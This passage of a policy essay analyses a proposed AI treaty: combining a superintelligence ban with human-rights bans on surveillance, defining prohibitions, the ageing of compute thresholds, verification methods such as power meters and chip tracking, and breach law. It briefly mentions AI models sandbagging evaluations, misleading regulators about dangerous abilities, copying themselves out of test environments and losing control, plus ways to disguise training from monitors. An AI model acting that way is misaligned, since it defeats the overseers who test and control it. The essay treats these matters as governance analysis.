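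There are also practical reasons to keep the list of obligations short. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker described an ideal treaty as one that prevents the danger, allows countries to verify compliance and costs little. A ban on social scoring would not help prevent that danger, and inspectors would have to check for something quite different. Scher and colleagues also want a text that is ready for countries to adopt quickly once leaders become alarmed. Adoption could take longer if negotiators first had to agree on which police uses of AI to forbid.

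The clearest statement in favour of separate texts comes from the drafters, who say "different aspects" of their proposal would probably fall under "different agreements". They point to nuclear weapons, where separate treaties created the International Atomic Energy Agency, limited the spread of weapons and reduced American and Soviet arsenals. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, makes almost the same remark and admits that its drafters are not well-versed in international law.

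However, the remark concerns the parts of their own proposal, such as chip monitoring and research limits. The drafters do not discuss human rights clauses at that point, so the remark is not an argument against them. If they expect even these closely connected parts to need several agreements, they would presumably expect a ban on social scoring to need a separate one too. But related agreements can share institutions, as in the nuclear example, where the agency created by one treaty carries out inspections under another.

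### The risk that governments abuse the monitoring

Intrusive monitoring without strong rights safeguards makes abuse more likely. A government that must keep records of AI researchers, their employment and their contacts with foreign inspectors could use the same records against dissidents. It could also use the ban on sharing prohibited research to silence critics of its own AI projects.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse central control of AI infrastructure, oversight of training and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. To limit misuse of the new powers, they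 suggest multilateral controls, narrow legal authority and transparency.

The comparison with uncontrolled development may justify the treaty but not the lack of safeguards, since a treaty with better safeguards would prevent superintelligence just as well. The American precedents show that governments can exercise such powers, but they don't show that governments exercise them fairly. The drafters offer their suggestions mainly as guidance for domestic law, where the least trustworthy governments would have the most freedom to ignore them.

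A few additions to the articles would protect rights much better. The treaty could give researchers a right to a lawyer during interviews, extend whistleblower protection to people who report abuse of the treaty's own powers, and let developers appeal to a panel independent of the Executive Council. The parties could adopt these changes without agreeing on social scoring or mass surveillance. But the United States and China would have to let outsiders review their inspectors' decisions, and the Scher draft is designed to leave those two governments in charge.

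## How each kind of prohibition is defined

A limit on training compute would not stop a ministry from tracking its opponents, and a company could still train a dangerous model by accident under a treaty that banned only such tracking. Negotiators of a combined treaty would therefore have to decide what to base its definitions on. The four main options are the purpose for which someone uses AI, the effect on people, what a system can do (or does in tests), and a proxy for the system's abilities, such as training compute.

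The table gives sample wording for two cases. The quoted words come from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing. The rest of the wording is illustrative.

| Definition | AI that tracks dissidents | AI that helps make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No one may use AI to identify or track people in order to punish or deter peaceful political activity. | No one may use AI to develop, produce or spread a biological weapon. |
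| Effect | No one may use AI in a way that prevents people from taking part in peaceful political activity. | No one may release or use AI that causes mass casualties through disease. |
| Capability | No one may supply AI that can recognise a person in a crowd and follow them from camera to camera. | No one may release AI that can "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". |
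| Proxy | No one may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. | The same clause |

### AI that tracks dissidents

Suppose an interior ministry combines street cameras, phone location records and social media posts to find the organisers of a peaceful protest and follow them. The purpose clause covers this programme whatever software the ministry uses, so it doesn't need rewriting when the software improves. Under the clause, the police can still use the same cameras to find a lost child.

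The ministry's reason for watching people is hard to prove because officials rarely write down that they want to frighten the opposition. They are more likely to say they were looking for arsonists, and a few people on the watch list may really be arson suspects. An investigator would have to infer the purpose from the names on the list, the searches officers ran, the features the ministry ordered from its supplier and what happened to the people it found. If the list included the whole leadership of an opposition party and only six people with criminal records, the arson story would not be believable. But the ministry holds nearly all of this evidence, and the supplier may truthfully say it knew nothing.

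Negotiators could make violations easier to prove by deleting "in order to punish or deter" and banning any tracking of people for their political activity. The clause would then also cover a party that uses AI to find its own supporters, or bodyguards who track a threatened opposition leader.

The effect clause makes the ministry's motive irrelevant. If arrests follow and the protests stop, the ministry has broken the rule even if it believed it was fighting crime. But effects can be hard to prove, because a secret programme may have no visible effect for years, and the police might have found the organisers through an informer anyway. The clause could also prohibit a camera network that the police use only against violent crime, if the cameras make some peaceful protesters stay at home.

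A capability clause could stop the ministry before it began, and nobody would need to prove intent. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil society post on the OECD's AI website, proposes a related rule about behaviour: developers should build systems that cannot conduct public surveillance even if a user orders them to. But a capability ban would also prevent the use of such a system to find a kidnapped child, because following a child's face through a crowd takes the same ability as following a dissident's. The ban might also miss the ministry's programme if officials assembled it from separate products for matching faces, mapping phones and sorting posts, none of which could follow a person through a crowd by itself.

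The compute clause is almost irrelevant here because it would not cover ordinary face-recognition software. It would cover a very large language model that the ministry used to read private messages, but it would also cover the same model used in a school.

### AI that helps make a biological weapon

A company might release a general-purpose model that can guide someone with little training through producing a dangerous virus, even if the company only wanted to sell an assistant to students and scientists.

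The purpose clause covers a terrorist who uses the model but not the company that released it. It rarely covers anyone by mistake, because vaccine researchers have a different purpose, although a government could disguise weapons work as vaccine research. It adds little for states, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to develop biological weapons by any method.

The effect clause does apply to the company, but only after people have died. Investigators would also need to establish how much the model contributed. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, separates catastrophes that AI directly causes from those in which it is merely involved. It excludes, for example, the case of a man who misreads an AI's objective analysis as approval of his plan to destroy humanity. Without a limit like this, the clause could cover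 a model that had only translated a textbook for the attacker. Negotiators could instead forbid a "substantial risk" of mass casualties, which would allow earlier action, but someone would then have to judge what the model could do.

That makes capability the most natural definition for this case. Before release, testers could give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, then compare how well they did on harmless tasks that need similar skills. The developer's good intentions would not matter. But the IDAIS wording doesn't specify how large an increase is "substantial", or whether the "actors" are novices or trained biologists. Read strictly, it could also forbid a model whose virology capabilities make it valuable for vaccine research.

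A rule about behaviour would be less restrictive, because a developer could keep the model's knowledge of biology as long as the model refused to help with weapons. The post on the OECD's website favours this approach and suggests that negotiators describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The post also proposes that developers be required to prove compliance, but concedes that developers of current language models "probably" can't. People keep finding prompts that defeat a model's refusals. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that further training can remove safeguards built into the model itself. A developer therefore can't guarantee that a model anyone can download will keep refusing.

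Test results can also mislead. A model may perform worse in a test than it could, so the IDAIS statement includes a separate red line against systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about dangerous abilities. Even a model that shows its full ability and passes may become dangerous later, if someone trains it further or connects it to laboratory software.

The compute clause avoids these problems because it applies before there is anything to test. It would stop the company if its model exceeded the limit, whatever anyone believed about the model's abilities. But it would not cover a small specialised model trained mainly on biological data, and it would prohibit a huge model that is good at translation but has no ability in virology.

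### Why compute thresholds age

A compute threshold becomes less effective each year, because better data and the kind of research that the Scher draft restricts make training more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C*/*gⁿ* in *n* years. A model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would be under a threshold of 10²⁵ once the requirement had fallen more than tenfold.

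Estimates of *g* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at roughly 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each level of ability had fallen. The result was 16 or about 60, depending on how the levels were combined.

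The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply a much lower figure, about 2.2 a year for models of around 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The last column of the table shows how long a tenfold fall would take under each estimate.

| Source | Yearly factor | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | 2.9 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 3.3 to 1.3 years |
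| Epoch AI | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 10 to 7 months |

None of these figures is reliable enough to write into a treaty. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon outgrow the tests that researchers use to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one of its own methods, if used carelessly, could indicate a yearly improvement by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. MIRI's high estimate suits its case for halting frontier development, but the estimate's author also gives a very wide range for the following year, from 2 to 200. Even at the lowest rate in the table, a fixed threshold would be badly out of date within a few years.

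The low estimate gives supporters of compute limits some hope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over an older design rose from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI. If much of the progress comes from scale, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also make its own threshold become outdated more slowly. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion about frontier models is a long extrapolation.

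Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using about 3% of the training compute. A treaty that let people keep using today's large models would leave those models available for distillation. Further training of an existing model also typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

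### Compute spent after the main training run

Compute thresholds also become outdated because developers now spend more compute after a model's initial training. Some of this goes to post-training, which improves the model by, for example, rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training. A threshold set between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the newer and more capable model.

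Negotiators could deal with part of this problem by counting post-training towards the limit, as Scher and colleagues do. Inference, the compute used to run a finished model, is harder to count. A model that works on a problem for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best, can do things it can't do in a single quick answer. Ansari suggests that, with enough inference compute, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴. He surveyed the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code, and found that none imposes a duty based on inference.

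In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that rapid growth in inference after release would "derail" governance based on training thresholds. In later work on OpenAI's reasoning models, he found that developers typically needed 10,000 times more reward-based training to match the gain from 100 times more inference. He concluded that most future gains from this method would require much more compute when models are used, which a training limit does not cover.

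One response is to combine training compute, *T*, and inference compute, *I*, in a single measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms, *a* log *T* + *b* log *I*. This is reasonable for research but awkward for a prohibition, because a developer knows *T* when training ends, but *I* depends on every later user. A legal model could become illegal because a customer let it run longer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also points out that counting all compute would be more intrusive, because inspectors would have to learn what people were using the compute for.

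The other response is to keep lowering the training threshold. Under the Scher draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. But Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He is less worried about inference, because reaching dangerous abilities that way may take large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

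Compute is therefore better as a trigger for closer examination than as the whole definition of a dangerous model. Regulators can use it to decide which training runs to look at first, then use a capability test to cover some of what compute misses.

### The general purpose criterion

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem. Many poisonous chemicals have ordinary uses, so a ban on the substances themselves would have closed factories, while a ban on a fixed list of weapons would have missed new ones. Lawyers call their solution the general purpose criterion. It is in Article II of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the treaty text from the organisation that inspects compliance, and works as follows:

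1. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Its origin and method of production make no difference.
2. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient used to make one), counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose.
3. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.
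4. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".
5. Three lists, called schedules, identify chemicals for specific checks. They do not limit the ban.

A waterworks, for example, may keep chlorine in amounts that suit the town's water supply. If an army fills shells with it, the chlorine is a chemical weapon, even though it isn't on any schedule. The rule on types and quantities makes the purpose test practical because inspectors can compare a stated purpose with the chemicals and amounts they find. A laboratory would struggle to justify needing a tonne of nerve agent for medical research.

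The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules determine how closely inspectors look at each chemical. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, negotiators chose the chemicals by their toxicity, history as weapons and commercial usefulness. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons or otherwise pose a high risk, and that have little or no permitted use. According to the World Trade Organization, the treaty strictly limits the transfer of these chemicals between countries. The parties can update the lists, and in 2020 they added Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, although making them as weapons was already a breach of the treaty.

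### Whether an AI treaty could copy it

An AI version might prohibit every system that could help cause mass casualties unless its operator held it for a permitted purpose. This would cover new models without naming them and leave room for vaccine research. It would be much better than a bare purpose clause because the operator would need a credible legitimate use.

However, a model's abilities, unlike sarin's toxicity, change when someone trains it further, gives it new tools or lets it run longer. A schedule of named models would soon be out of date. Negotiators could instead list test results, training methods or sensitive kinds of data, such as data from experiments that make viruses spread more easily. The Scher draft includes a list of permitted techniques, and developers may use only those in larger training runs.

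Quantity is an even weaker guide to purpose, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme can each work from a single copy of a model, and further copies cost almost nothing. Barnett puts the files of the leading downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could look at who has access to a model and how much hardware it runs on, but both are weaker evidence of purpose than a tonne of nerve agent.

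The criterion is unsuitable for loss of control. A company that wants to cure cancer could still build a system that escapes, so a peaceful purpose should be no defence. Scher and colleagues make a related point about the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people. They note that such wording is not meant to prevent people from making the forbidden thing by accident, which a ban on superintelligence must do.

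The criterion may be more useful for surveillance. A treaty could presume that a system for tracking people is illegal unless the authority shows a permitted purpose, and require the system's scale to match that purpose. A search for 40 murder suspects, for example, would not justify storing the movements of an entire city for five years. Investigators would still need access to the system, but they would not need written proof of the government's real motive. Negotiators would have to rewrite the list of permitted purposes, because if they copied "law enforcement" from the chemical treaty, an interior ministry could use it to justify the tracking.

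### One definitions article with separate tests

A single definitions article could serve both kinds of prohibition only if it contained a separate test for each. Use bans need a purpose test, with effects and scale as evidence of the real purpose. Catastrophic-risk prohibitions need a capability test that applies regardless of the developer's intent, with compute as an early trigger. Zeng and colleagues support this division, arguing that red lines against existential risk should be distinct from existing regulatory bans and should hold even when an AI's internal safeguards fail.

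The two tests could share some vocabulary, such as "developer", "release" and "AI system". "AI system" would need a careful definition, because the Scher draft's commentary would exclude image recognition, which a ban on mass surveillance has to cover. The article could define AI broadly and apply the catastrophic-risk rules only to a narrower class of models. Compute limits and test methods could go in an annex that a technical body revises every year, while the use bans could stay in the main text because they would need fewer changes. A ban on "superhuman persuasion" would have to meet both tests, which is easier to arrange in one treaty than across two.

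## How compliance with each kind could be checked

Treaty members need evidence of whether the others comply, and violations of the two kinds of prohibition leave very different evidence. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them, megawatts of electricity and cooling equipment. A surveillance or scoring programme can run on a few ordinary servers, but it involves databases, contracts with suppliers, and laws or orders that authorise it. It also relies on officials, some of whom leak documents, and harms people, some of whom complain.

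### The two cases in numbers

Consider a developer with 10,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 in a number format that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. Scher and colleagues assumed 50% when they estimated training costs for their draft treaty. After 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the developer has used

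10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is about 30 times the limit in the Scher draft.

A city's face-recognition network needs far less. Assume that it has 10,000 cameras, that each picks up 10 faces a second, and that the software needs 10¹⁰ FLOP to convert a face into the string of numbers it compares with a watch list. These are round figures for illustration, with the last one typical of a mid-sized image-recognition program. The whole city then needs

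10⁴ × 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

which three of the developer's chips could supply at 40% of their full speed. Finding the faces in the video takes extra computation, and more accurate software may need more for each face. But even if the true figure were 100 times higher, the city would need only about 250 chips. It could also buy cameras that process faces themselves, and then there would be no cluster of chips to find.

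Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how easily outsiders could find data centres of different sizes in *How to Catch a GPU*. The table combines their descriptions with the time each site would need to reach the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, again at 40% of full speed. The last row shows the city's network, with power use scaled down from their figures.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Appearance from outside |
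|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Over 9 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 3 | 3 kW | 26 years | Nothing unusual |

Chip monitoring could therefore detect the developer but not the city, whose network uses about as much power as an electric kettle. The table also shows that the margin for detecting frontier AI is narrow, because a developer with 1,000 chips could break the Scher draft's limit in a month, in a building that looks like ordinary business premises.

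Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only data centres with more than about 10,000 H100 chips. Their estimate rests on a single study, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a government that hid a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips.

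### Methods for frontier AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres, because satellites miss small sites. A register of new chips is realistic because very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

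Chips already in use are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for 100 training runs like the one above, though they probably have many owners.

Inspectors could start visiting known data centres almost immediately if governments let them in. They could count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. But counting chips doesn't show whether they are being used for training or inference, and a treaty that limits training has to distinguish the two.

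One way to tell whether a data centre is training a model or answering users' requests is to measure its power use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, which gives the site's power use a regular rhythm. Chips that answer requests have no common rhythm, because the requests start and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that an inspector could attach to a data centre's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate.

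They then tried eight ways of hiding. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each training step, which concealed up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, an operator using the disguise needed about two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model. These results are promising for a cheap device, but nobody has repeated them in a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

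Network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, would reveal more because inspectors could compare the traffic with the operator's declared work. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips. For example, chips in groups of 128 could exchange data quickly within their group but only slowly with other groups. Each group could still run models that answer text questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

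Manufacturers could also build checks into the chips. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could imitate it from somewhere else. According to Scher and Thiergart, engineers might need less than two years to design and test a separate monitoring processor that could be added to existing chips.

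Model evaluation is the only one of these methods that tests capability directly. Inspectors would have to make sure that the developer had not substituted a weaker model, and the developer would want protection against theft of the real one. Solving both problems would still not be enough. MIRI judged in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

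Broader studies suggest that technical checks are not ready for use now but could be in future. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposed six largely independent kinds of check: features built into chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expected that cheats could evade the first three, which are technical, until researchers made substantial progress. The later work on power meters improves one of these three, but so far only in simulation.

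None of this equipment would reveal much about the city's cameras. A register of AI chips might not include the city's hardware, and a power meter would at most show that the chips were running a finished model, which the treaty allows. Testing the software would only confirm the undisputed fact that it recognises faces. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their methods to cases where thousands of chips are used for months, partly to keep governments from intruding on smaller computers.

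Some catastrophic-risk rules are almost as hard to check with hardware as human rights bans are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". To check a research ban, he proposes search warrants and access to company records, as well as the interviews and auditors in the Scher draft. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which is a precedent for the auditors. Investigators checking human rights bans would want much the same powers.

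### Methods for use bans

Under the main UN human rights treaties, governments report regularly to committees of independent experts, and civil society groups can submit their own reports. A government is unlikely to report its own illegal programme, but an AI treaty could make concealment harder by requiring a public register of the AI systems each state uses, with their purpose, supplier and legal basis. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already includes a register of government AI applications among its indicators of a country's preparedness for frontier AI risks.

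Journalists could compare such a register with public tenders and budgets. If they found a camera network the government had not listed, they would have evidence of a breach without having to prove why the police wanted it. Inspectors who monitor chips similarly check what an operator has declared, then look for anything it has left out.

Complaints are useful only if people know that a programme has affected them. Someone who loses a benefit because of a low score may receive a letter, but someone whose face the police matched at a protest may never find out. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police had arrested a man in the Moscow metro after a peaceful solo protest. Russian law did not require them to record their use of face recognition, so he had no document to prove they had used it on him. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because they had identified him so quickly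 and the government did not deny it outright, and found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

The treaty could require authorities to log every search, and it could allow investigators to presume a violation if a log was missing. Auditors with access to the logs could then check whether each search matched a warrant.

Court cases can also reveal how a system works, or at least that a government refuses to explain it. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link records from several public bodies and pick out people who seemed more likely to commit benefit fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to privacy, partly because outsiders could not check how the system reached its results.

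Where courts lack independence, outsiders may still find evidence of violations. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of an app that police in Xinjiang, in western China, used to enter information about residents. The organisation's researchers took apart the app's code without the government's cooperation and showed that the system flagged lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity, for investigation.

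These methods can prove that a programme exists but are poor at proving that one does not. A country with no complaints may have no illegal surveillance, or its people may be too frightened to complain. There is a public judgment against the Netherlands because the country has independent courts and active campaign groups. A treaty body that only counted complaints would therefore judge the most open countries most harshly. Power meters don't have this bias, provided the government lets inspectors install them.

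### Evidence that both kinds could share

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start without new technology, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. One reporting office could receive tips about both secret training and secret surveillance. An engineer at a cloud company might find either, and should not have to work out which treaty article applies before asking for protection.

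Rewards would be harder to arrange. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. When the offender is a government, there may be no penalty to share, so the treaty would need its own fund.

Incident reports could also go into one database. A company might report that a model had copied itself out of a test environment, and a police force might report that a false match had led to a wrongful arrest. In both cases, other countries would want to know which system was involved, who ran it and what went wrong. The escaped model is more urgent because other governments may need a warning within hours. Such reports are mainly useful for accidents, since an operator deliberately breaking the rules has good reason not to file one.

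Inspectors with access to deployed systems could sometimes check both kinds of rule at once, for example by testing whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons and whether it tries to manipulate its users. Baker and colleagues think their methods could check whether widely used models follow some norms on individual rights, because inspectors could examine the training data and the filters on users' requests. They warn that tests of public products miss secret deployments, and that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and give them special treatment. A police database usually has no public version to test, so inspectors would need access to its logs and watch lists.

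### Private data and state secrets

Developers fear that inspectors will steal their models, and governments fear that inspectors will see military work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a checking scheme might be reasonable for road traffic data but impractical for state secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a possible technical solution for data centres, which is to use one that both sides have inspected and trust, where software could examine sensitive material without exposing it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal secrets. A power meter is simpler and discloses little, because it shows that training is under way but not what the model is learning.

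Checking bans on particular uses of AI requires more revealing evidence, such as the names on a police watch list. A national judge with security clearance could read the list and give the treaty body only a conclusion, but other governments would then have to trust the judge. People who think they are on the list could consent to the release of their own records, but not of anyone else's.

Checks on frontier AI can also become surveillance. One method Scher describes is software that scans users' prompts to AI models and the models' answers to catch prohibited research. The software would have to cover almost all the relevant chips to give high confidence in compliance. He suggests automated tools that pass only suspicious cases to human reviewers.

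A treaty that banned mass surveillance and required such scanning would nearly contradict itself. Negotiators could limit the scans to a few prohibited subjects, require immediate deletion of everything else and forbid the police to use the results. The conflict is a reason to prefer a combined treaty, because its negotiators would have to resolve the problem before they finished the text. If two groups wrote separate treaties, a state that joined both might discover only later that it could not easily comply with both.

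### Different checks in one treaty

A single treaty can contain both kinds of prohibition even though checking them requires different evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention already applies different checks to different lists of chemicals. Article III of the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, including inspections, while Article VI commits all parties to negotiate on disarmament in good faith but provides no inspections. An AI treaty could similarly use chip monitoring to check compliance with its limits on training, and reports, complaints and audits to check compliance with its use bans.

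States without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers neglect Article VI. Governments could neglect the use bans in the same way if they put their money and attention into the part of the AI treaty that they can measure. Checks on the use bans would be easier to start, though, because courts, complaints and audits already exist, while checks on data centres may take years to develop. Negotiators could bring the articles into force at different times, as long as the training limits did not have to wait for perfect equipment.

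Inspections based on suspicion would be difficult for both kinds of prohibition. Scher notes that no state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. AMC Insights (2026) adds that governments tend not to use such rights when a great power backs the suspect, and proposes that unusual compute data trigger inspections automatically. Bans on particular uses of AI have no equivalent data to trigger an inspection. A set number of credible complaints could trigger one instead, but most inspections would then take place in countries where people can complain safely.

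Getting access for inspectors is a bigger obstacle to a combined treaty than choosing inspection methods. A government might let foreign engineers count its chips but refuse to show anyone its police watch lists. If it had to accept both inspections or neither, it might refuse both. Separate mandates would reduce that risk, because an engineer who checks a power meter doesn't need to read police files. Rights advocates would have to accept that chip inspectors could not report a surveillance programme they came across, as under the Scher draft.

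## What follows a breach or a withdrawal

The usual threat behind a treaty is that if one state stops complying, the others will too. This threat deters forbidden training runs much more than it deters mass surveillance. If two rivals have agreed not to train models above 10²⁴ FLOP and one does so in secret, the other can resume its own training and deny its rival a lead. But if a government puts its own residents under mass surveillance, another government gains nothing by doing the same at home, because it would only harm its own people and the first government might not care.

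Even for frontier AI, retaliating in kind works only against some dangers. A state that fears falling behind has reason to train a matching model. But if it fears that its rival's model will escape human control, training a second dangerous model adds to the danger. A government that believed the warnings behind the Scher draft would want to stop the first training run rather than match it.

### Suspension after a breach

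Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules on breach, which a treaty can override with its own (FCDO, 1980). The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, although governments widely accept its main rules on breach as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Only a "material" breach gives the other parties a right to suspend or end a treaty. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) uses "material" rather than "fundamental" because a secondary provision may have been important in persuading a state to join. A refusal to admit inspectors could therefore be a material breach, even though inspection isn't the treaty's ultimate aim.

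A material breach of a treaty with more than two parties permits these responses:

- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or end it. They may do this only towards the offender or among all the parties.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend all or part of the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any other party may suspend all or part of the treaty for itself if one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party" as regards further performance.

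The Commission wrote the last rule with disarmament in mind. A state that rearms because a neighbour has cheated also breaks its promise to every other party, so without the rule it would have to wait for unanimous agreement or break the law. The same is true of a limit on training compute, because a state that trains a model above the limit breaks its promise to every party.

Article 60(5) makes an exception for provisions that protect "the human person" in treaties "of a humanitarian character", especially bans on reprisals. For example, a state may not mistreat prisoners of war even if its enemy does. Governments added this paragraph at the Vienna conference on a Swiss proposal; it was not in the Commission's draft. Most international lawyers think it covers human rights treaties as well as the laws of war. A separate treaty against mass surveillance would therefore probably still bind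 its other parties after one of them broke it.

The Convention's procedure is slow for AI, since a large developer could reach the Scher draft's training limit within days. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months for objections. The wait can be shorter in cases of "special urgency", which the Convention doesn't define. If any party objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement, and after a further 12 months either side may start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report.

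A training limit would also be hard to restore after a suspension. Under Article 72, states must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's return to operation. But a model trained during the suspension would still exist afterwards, and its developer would have little reason to delete it.

### A breach of the surveillance ban

Suppose country A belongs to a combined treaty. It observes the training limit but builds a national system that tracks everyone by face and phone, which the treaty forbids. Country B, home to several frontier developers, condemns the system and announces that it will no longer observe the training limit.

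A's breach is probably material. The Commission described a material breach as a breach of a provision essential to "any object or purpose" of the treaty, so B needn't show that surveillance was the treaty's main concern. However, B may have lost its right to complain if it knew about the system for years and acted as though the treaty remained fully in force. The table shows what B could do if it still had that right.

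| Rule in Article 60 | Could B suspend the training limit? |
|---|---|
| Unanimous agreement of the other parties | Yes |
| B is specially affected, for example because A tracks B's citizens | Only towards A, which doesn't help B, because it would still owe compliance to everyone else |
| A breach that radically changes every party's position | Disputed, but probably not |
| Protection of the human person | This rule gives B no right to suspend anything, and probably stops it from suspending the surveillance ban |

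B's best argument is that the rule on radical change refers to the treaty's "character". B could say that a treaty with a training limit has the required character, so any material breach allows any party to suspend any part of it. The better reading is that the breach itself must change every party's position, because the International Law Commission was concerned with states that a violation had left exposed to a threat. A's cameras do not make it more dangerous for B to keep complying with the training limit.

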